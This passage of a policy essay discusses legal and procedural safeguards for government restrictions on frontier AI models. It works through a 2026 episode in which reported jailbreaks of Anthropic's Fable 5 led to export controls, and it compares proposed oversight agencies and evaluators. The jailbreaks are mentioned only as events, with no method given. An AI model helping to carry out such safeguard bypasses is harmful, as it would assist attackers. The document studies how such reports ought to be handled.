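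The weak point is the word "comparable". In June an administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the bar that Mythos had set. If models must be equally capable overall to count as comparable, the strongest model never has a comparator and its developer has no protection. Anthropic's own proposal has this flaw, because it asks for the same standards only for models "of equivalent capabilities". A better test would compare what the attack produces from each model. If five models write the same exploit, they are comparable for that purpose. Officials could still restrict the strongest one alone by showing that the attack got more out of it.

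This duty could also make officials reluctant to run tests, because a test might oblige them to restrict five popular models in one week. The law would therefore have to set a deadline and let the evaluator choose the comparison models.

### Notice, and what a company can learn in a security case

A right to notice and reply requires officials to tell a company what they think is wrong, show it the evidence and consider its answer before the order takes effect. This protects companies from false reports and exposes officials who have no evidence. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials gave the company no details of the threat when they set their 90-minute deadline in June.

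*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) shows that officials can usually reveal some of the evidence in security cases, though they often object that they can't. CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, is a group of senior officials who review foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. In March 2012 the Ralls Corporation, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, near a US military installation. CFIUS restricted access to the sites, and in September President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

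Ralls had met CFIUS officials, answered their questions and submitted arguments, but it had never seen the evidence. The D.C. Circuit ruled that this violated due process. Before the president acted, the government should have told Ralls what it planned to do, given it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. It could withhold classified evidence. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the judges held that they could still review the procedure that led to it. They ruled for Ralls even though they doubted that a better procedure would have changed the outcome. Judge Henderson, who dissented in Anthropic's case 12 years later, wrote the opinion.

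The ruling matters for frontier models because under it, talking with officials is a poor substitute for seeing their evidence. Anthropic spent hours on the phone with officials on June 12, much as Ralls had spent time in meetings. Anthropic had Amazon's report but could only assume that officials were relying on it alone.

*Ralls* has limits, though. *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS* (Wakeman, 2014) treats as key the fact that Ralls already owned the wind-farm companies when the review began, so it had property to lose. A developer whose model is on sale has customers and contracts and could make a similar argument, though the government would probably reply that nobody has a vested right to export. A developer still waiting to launch has a much weaker claim. If review moves to before release, the Constitution might not supply a right to notice, so Congress would have to write one into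 the statute.

The remedy was also slow, as the ruling came almost 22 months after Obama's order. That November a district judge told CFIUS to give Ralls the unclassified material, list whatever it withheld as confidential advice to the president, consider Ralls's written rebuttal and make a new recommendation. Daly (2014), in *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*, doubted that the unclassified information would tell Ralls enough to answer the government's concerns. The two sides settled the following year.

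As Daly's doubt suggests, officials could evade disclosure by classifying everything that matters and handing over a file of newspaper articles. A frontier developer is better placed than Ralls was, because it may employ people with security clearances. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic to handle Top Secret material, so officials could have shown the classified part of their case to a few of the company's staff. The main drawback of giving notice is that a dangerous model may stay in use while the company prepares its answer.

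### Written findings, milder remedies and expiry dates

A written finding states the danger, the evidence for it and why a milder measure would not work, which stops officials from changing their reasons later. The public accounts of what happened in June seem to conflict. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers thought both its old and its new safeguards extraordinarily strong, but a US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and made the company do more. Both accounts could be true if the safeguards were strong in general but still let Amazon's technique through, and a signed page from CAISI would have settled whether they were.

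Officials can defeat the purpose of a written finding by writing it after they have decided, as the Pentagon did with its risk memo on Anthropic. The law could require technical staff to sign and date their assessment before the decision. A finding takes perhaps a day to write, and the public version may have to wait until the developer has fixed the flaw. If the law also required written reasons for taking no action on a confirmed report, the record would include cases where officials favoured a developer by leaving it alone.

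Graduated remedies give officials something to do short of a ban. Rasser proposes four steps:

- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer would fix the flaw and watch for misuse.
- For moderate help to attackers, it would limit access and keep more detailed logs.
- For a high-risk ability behind safeguards that people can bypass, the agency would impose temporary restrictions and require a repair.
- For an acute threat to national security, it would issue an emergency order and begin a classified review.

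An official who wanted to hurt a company would have to explain why the first or second step was not enough, but could still do so by exaggerating the danger. Sacks's description of Fable 5's exploit as a cyber weapon would have put it near the top of this list, while Anthropic's description would have put it at the bottom, so the steps need an agreed scale of severity. The gentler steps also attract less attention. An agency could order one developer, but not its rivals, to keep extra logs after every minor report, and few people outside the company would notice.

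An expiry date shifts the pressure to act quickly from the company to the government. The June controls had no end date, so Anthropic lost business every day until it agreed to terms. Under Rasser's plan, the government would bear the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if officials missed their deadlines. But a harmful model could return to the market because an understaffed agency ran out of time. Officials could also issue a nearly identical order the next day, unless the law required new evidence or a judge's approval.

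Expiry does not prevent favouritism and could hide it. An official could restrict a favoured company's model for appearances, deliberately miss the deadline and let the order lapse without declaring the model safe. Requiring a written determination even after an order lapses would make this harder.

### Competitors, courts and Congress

Jassy was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns about Anthropic's models that week, according to *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Arab News. Axios counted at least five other companies. Officials have not named them, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's rivals helped get its models banned.

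A record of contacts would list who called, whom they spoke to, what they asked for and what they stood to gain. The last item needs care because a company can have mixed interests in a rival. Rasser calls Amazon a competitor of Anthropic, but Amazon had also invested at least $13 billion in the company, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Herrera and Nolan also report that Jassy told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other laboratories. If an official file had included a note of that call, somebody would have had to explain why the government restricted only Anthropic's models.

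Companies may hesitate to report a real flaw if the developer will learn who reported it, so the law might keep their names confidential for a few months. Officials can evade record-keeping by using personal phones or go-betweens. Recusal, where an official with a conflict of interest steps aside, has a similar weakness because subordinates usually know what their boss wants. It would still have helped at the Pentagon, where the official who assessed Anthropic's risk was also negotiating against it. Recusal can't do much about the president, at whose direction Lutnick phoned Amodei on June 12, according to the US official who spoke to Axios.

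Court review lets a judge who has no stake in the outcome examine the file. But companies often don't sue, and Anthropic didn't sue over the export controls. Anthropic's framework includes an option that would require the agency to sue for every remedy, so review would not depend on the company suing. In an emergency the agency could act first, but the measure would end after a set period unless the court upheld it. Judges would need technical help and closed hearings, and the case would take time from the experts studying the model.

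Officials can also withdraw an order before a judge rules on it, though this doesn't always prevent review. In *Ralls*, CFIUS's original order was no longer in force when the case reached the D.C. Circuit, but the judges reviewed the claim anyway because such orders are too short-lived to litigate fully and the company was likely to face another. The court generally considers government actions lasting less than two years too short to litigate fully. A developer that releases a new model every few months could make the same argument about an 18-day ban. Courts can do much less about a decision to leave a favoured company alone, since nobody has an order to challenge.

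Reports to Congress could cover those decisions. Officials would tell the relevant committees within days about every order and every informal request, and list the confirmed reports they didn't act on. A classified annex would protect sensitive details, although every additional reader makes a leak more likely. Officials could evade the requirement by reporting late or vaguely, and a committee chair from the president's party may not complain. One of the two laws that Hegseth used against Anthropic already requires the secretary to explain such decisions to Congress, and that didn't deter him.

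### The protections in Anthropic's framework and Rasser's agency

Anthropic and Rasser both want the government to have the power to restrict dangerous models, and both have proposed ways to keep officials from misusing it. Anthropic presents most of its protections as options that legislators can "mix and match", whereas Rasser describes a single agency that Congress could build around CAISI.

| | Anthropic's framework | Rasser's agency |
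|---|---|---|
| Basis for a restriction | Under one option, only listed violations, never the agency's own view of the risk | A finding that someone independent has validated, plus a written determination |
| Emergencies | Under one option, a provisional measure that ends unless a court upholds it | A 72-hour review, then a temporary order and a written determination within 30 days |
| Evaluators | Free of financial ties to the developer; possibly rated and randomly assigned | Several accredited evaluators in competition |
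| Funding | Government money or a common pool, which the industry might finance | Money from Congress, with no industry fees |
| Equal treatment | A rule against helping or harming a developer for reasons unrelated to the listed risks | The same process for every developer whose model raises similar questions |
| Leadership and oversight | Not specified | Fixed, staggered terms; audits by Congress's Government Accountability Office; a law that expires unless Congress renews it |

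Anthropic's equal-treatment rule is unusual because it forbids officials to favour a developer as well as to disadvantage one. But the framework lets a developer challenge only the remedies that the agency seeks, so a company that thought the agency had treated a rival too leniently would have no obvious way to enforce the rule. Rasser's auditors could partly fill this gap, because they could compare decisions over several years and read files that outsiders can't see.

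The two designs also differ in how they would fund the evaluator. With an industry pool, the evaluator wouldn't depend on any one developer, but it would still depend on developers as a group. Money from Congress would make it independent of the industry but expose it to pressure from politicians. Rasser refers to proposals to give CAISI $100 million a year and wants the funding protected by statute. That would help, although a later Congress could still change the statute.

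### Could companies capture the agency?

Critics of an independent agency say industry would end up controlling it. Rasser answers that the present system is already captured. In June a company's private report to a cabinet secretary led to a ban, and the public saw neither independent tests nor written reasons. He concludes that an agency would carry strictly less risk of capture.

An improvised order can do a great deal of damage, but it is temporary. Companies have a reason to try to capture a permanent agency, and if they succeeded, it might officially approve dangerous models for years. A good argument for the agency is that outsiders would have a chance of noticing the capture, because they could compare its findings with its decisions and one evaluator's results with another's.

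Competition between evaluators could make things worse if developers choose and pay them, because the most lenient evaluators would get the most work. Rasser doesn't say who would pick the evaluator in each case. Anthropic's random assignment would fit well into his design.

Staffing is harder. Rasser wants waiting periods before people can move between the agency and the industry, but few people can test a frontier model well, and many of them work for developers. He proposes paying above normal government salaries and borrowing experts from the NSA and the national laboratories. Borrowed experts would depend less on the industry, but they might not be neutral. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls on Anthropic even before Fable 5 came out.

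### Could a dangerous model do harm during the hearing?

If attackers are already using a company's model against a power grid, officials should not have to wait for the company's written reply before acting. Courts generally accept that officials may act first in a real emergency and hear the other side soon afterwards. But it is difficult to keep the emergency procedure from becoming routine.

Developers take months to test their own products, but Rasser argues that an emergency review can be faster because it only has to check one specific claim against results the agency already has from testing the model before release. This is plausible for a software exploit, because evaluators can run it and see whether it works. It is less plausible for a claim that a model helps people make a pathogen, because evaluators can't safely carry out that experiment in three days and would have to rely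 on expert opinion. The agency would also have no earlier results for any model it hadn't tested, such as one from a foreign developer.

As Rasser describes it, the temporary order comes after the 72-hour review, so even a model that posed an acute threat would remain available for three days. Congress could close this gap by letting officials suspend a model immediately for the length of the review, if a named official signed a statement that serious harm was likely in the meantime. A three-day suspension would hurt a company, especially in launch week, but it would give officials much less leverage than an indefinite ban. If officials repeatedly suspended one developer's models over claims that evaluators then rejected, Congress could see the pattern.

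### Presidential control after Trump v. Slaughter

The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026, the day before Lutnick lifted the last controls on Fable 5. The Court held, six to three, that Congress may not stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had been the legal basis for the independence of many federal agencies.

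This ruling would almost certainly apply to an AI agency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it enforces a law against private parties. Ordering a developer to withdraw a model is a clear example. On the same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection from removal without cause because of the Fed's distinct history, which a new AI agency would lack.

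The ruling badly weakens the fixed terms in Rasser's plan, which he published more than three weeks later without discussing the decision. Congress can still set terms of, for example, six years and stagger them so that no president would normally fill every seat at once. But a president who disliked a finding could immediately dismiss the people responsible for it.

The Congressional Research Service describes other tools Congress can use. Congress can require the Senate to confirm the agency's leaders, and it can require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority, for the agency to act. On a board of five with three members from the president's party, a rule that four must agree would require at least one vote from the other side. These rules could slow the agency or stop it from acting at all. The four-vote rule would also make it easier to spare a favoured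 company, even as it made it harder to punish a disfavoured one, because two friendly members could block any order. And a president could dismiss the opposition's members, leaving too few members to restrict anyone.

Other protections don't depend on who holds office. If the statute voids any order that lacks an independently validated finding, a new agency head has to obey the same rule as the predecessor the president dismissed, and a court can enforce it. Private evaluators are also harder to remove than officials, although the agency might withdraw their accreditation. Rasser wants allied governments to recognise one another's security evaluations, which would bring in testers whom no American president can dismiss, although American officials could still ignore their results. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, had already found its own jailbreak of Fable 5.

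The Court did not decide whether the president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials whom an agency head appoints. Congress might therefore still be able to protect a chief tester who reports on models but has no power to restrict them. This is a reason to keep the testers separate from the officials who issue orders.

### Replaying the June jailbreak report

The table compares the events of June with what would probably have happened if Congress had created Rasser's agency a year earlier, given it enough staff, and required a record of contacts and a check of comparable models.

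| Date | What happened | Under the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 9 | Anthropic told officials several times about the coming release, and they did not object, according to a source close to the company | The agency tests both models for 30 days and gives written findings |
| Thursday, June 11 | Jassy mentions the jailbreak on a call about something else, then tells Bessent; other companies begin calling officials | Bessent forwards the report; the agency logs the calls, sends Anthropic the evidence and starts a 72-hour review |
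| Friday, June 12 | Anthropic gets 90 minutes to withdraw the models, then Lutnick's letter; users lose access by about 10 p.m. | Evaluators try the technique on Fable 5 and on rival models; Anthropic replies |
| Saturday, June 13 | Amodei phones officials and fails to persuade them | Evaluators check whether the technique unlocks anything worse |
| Sunday, June 14 | Anthropic's engineers reach Washington | The agency chooses a remedy and explains it in writing |
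| Tuesday, June 16 | Talks reach an impasse | Anthropic can ask a court for a fast hearing on any restriction |
| June 26 | Lutnick lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 | Evaluators test Anthropic's repair |
| June 30 | Lutnick lifts the remaining controls | The agency can end any restriction if the repair works |
| July 14 | Both models have been back for almost two weeks | Deadline for the full determination, counting from June 14; an order without one lapses |

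If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, evaluators following the procedure would have found by the weekend that other models could write the same code, and the agency would have ordered a repair instead of a ban. Anthropic would still have needed about two weeks to build and test its new classifier, but customers could have used Fable 5 throughout instead of losing access for 18 days.

If Sacks's account is right, Rasser's procedure would have been slower to take Fable 5 offline. The model went offline on Friday night, but under Rasser's rules it would have stayed available until Sunday night, giving attackers about two more days with what Sacks called a cyber weapon. The procedure might also have been slower to restore access. The agency could have kept a temporary restriction in place for 30 days, until July 14, and a cautious agency often uses all the time it has. Lutnick's improvised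 process, which involved daily meetings and had a worldwide outage to end, finished sooner.

The result for Mythos 5 depends less on which side is right. According to the Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was the South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA objected to this before Amazon's jailbreak was known. This suggests that some officials already wanted controls and that the jailbreak gave them an occasion to impose them, although their reason was still a security concern rather than a grudge.

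A requirement for written findings would have separated the two problems. The agency would have had to state its worry about partners, and the natural remedy would have been to remove the ones it distrusted. A source close to Anthropic says the company had already quickly cut off a telecommunications company when officials asked. If so, neither concern required banning Mythos 5 for the hospitals, banks and software companies that were using it for defence.

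Testing before release might have made the biggest difference. Britain's testers broke Fable 5's safeguards within hours, so American testers would probably have found some jailbreak in May, before the model had any customers who could lose access. Officials and Anthropic could then have argued before the launch about how much the jailbreak mattered. However, the testers might not have found Amazon's particular technique, and a long argument would have delayed the release past June 9.

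The procedure would also have worked less well if the president had been determined to shut the models down. When Amodei phoned Lutnick on the night of June 12 to say that the letter would force both models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to the official who spoke to Axios. A commerce secretary with that goal could have pressured the agency or asked the president to replace its head. He would still have needed a validated finding by Sunday, and evaluators would have had results from rival models by then. If Congress had also allowed an immediate suspension during the review, Fable 5 could have gone offline on Friday night, as it did, but without a validated finding it would have been back by Monday morning.
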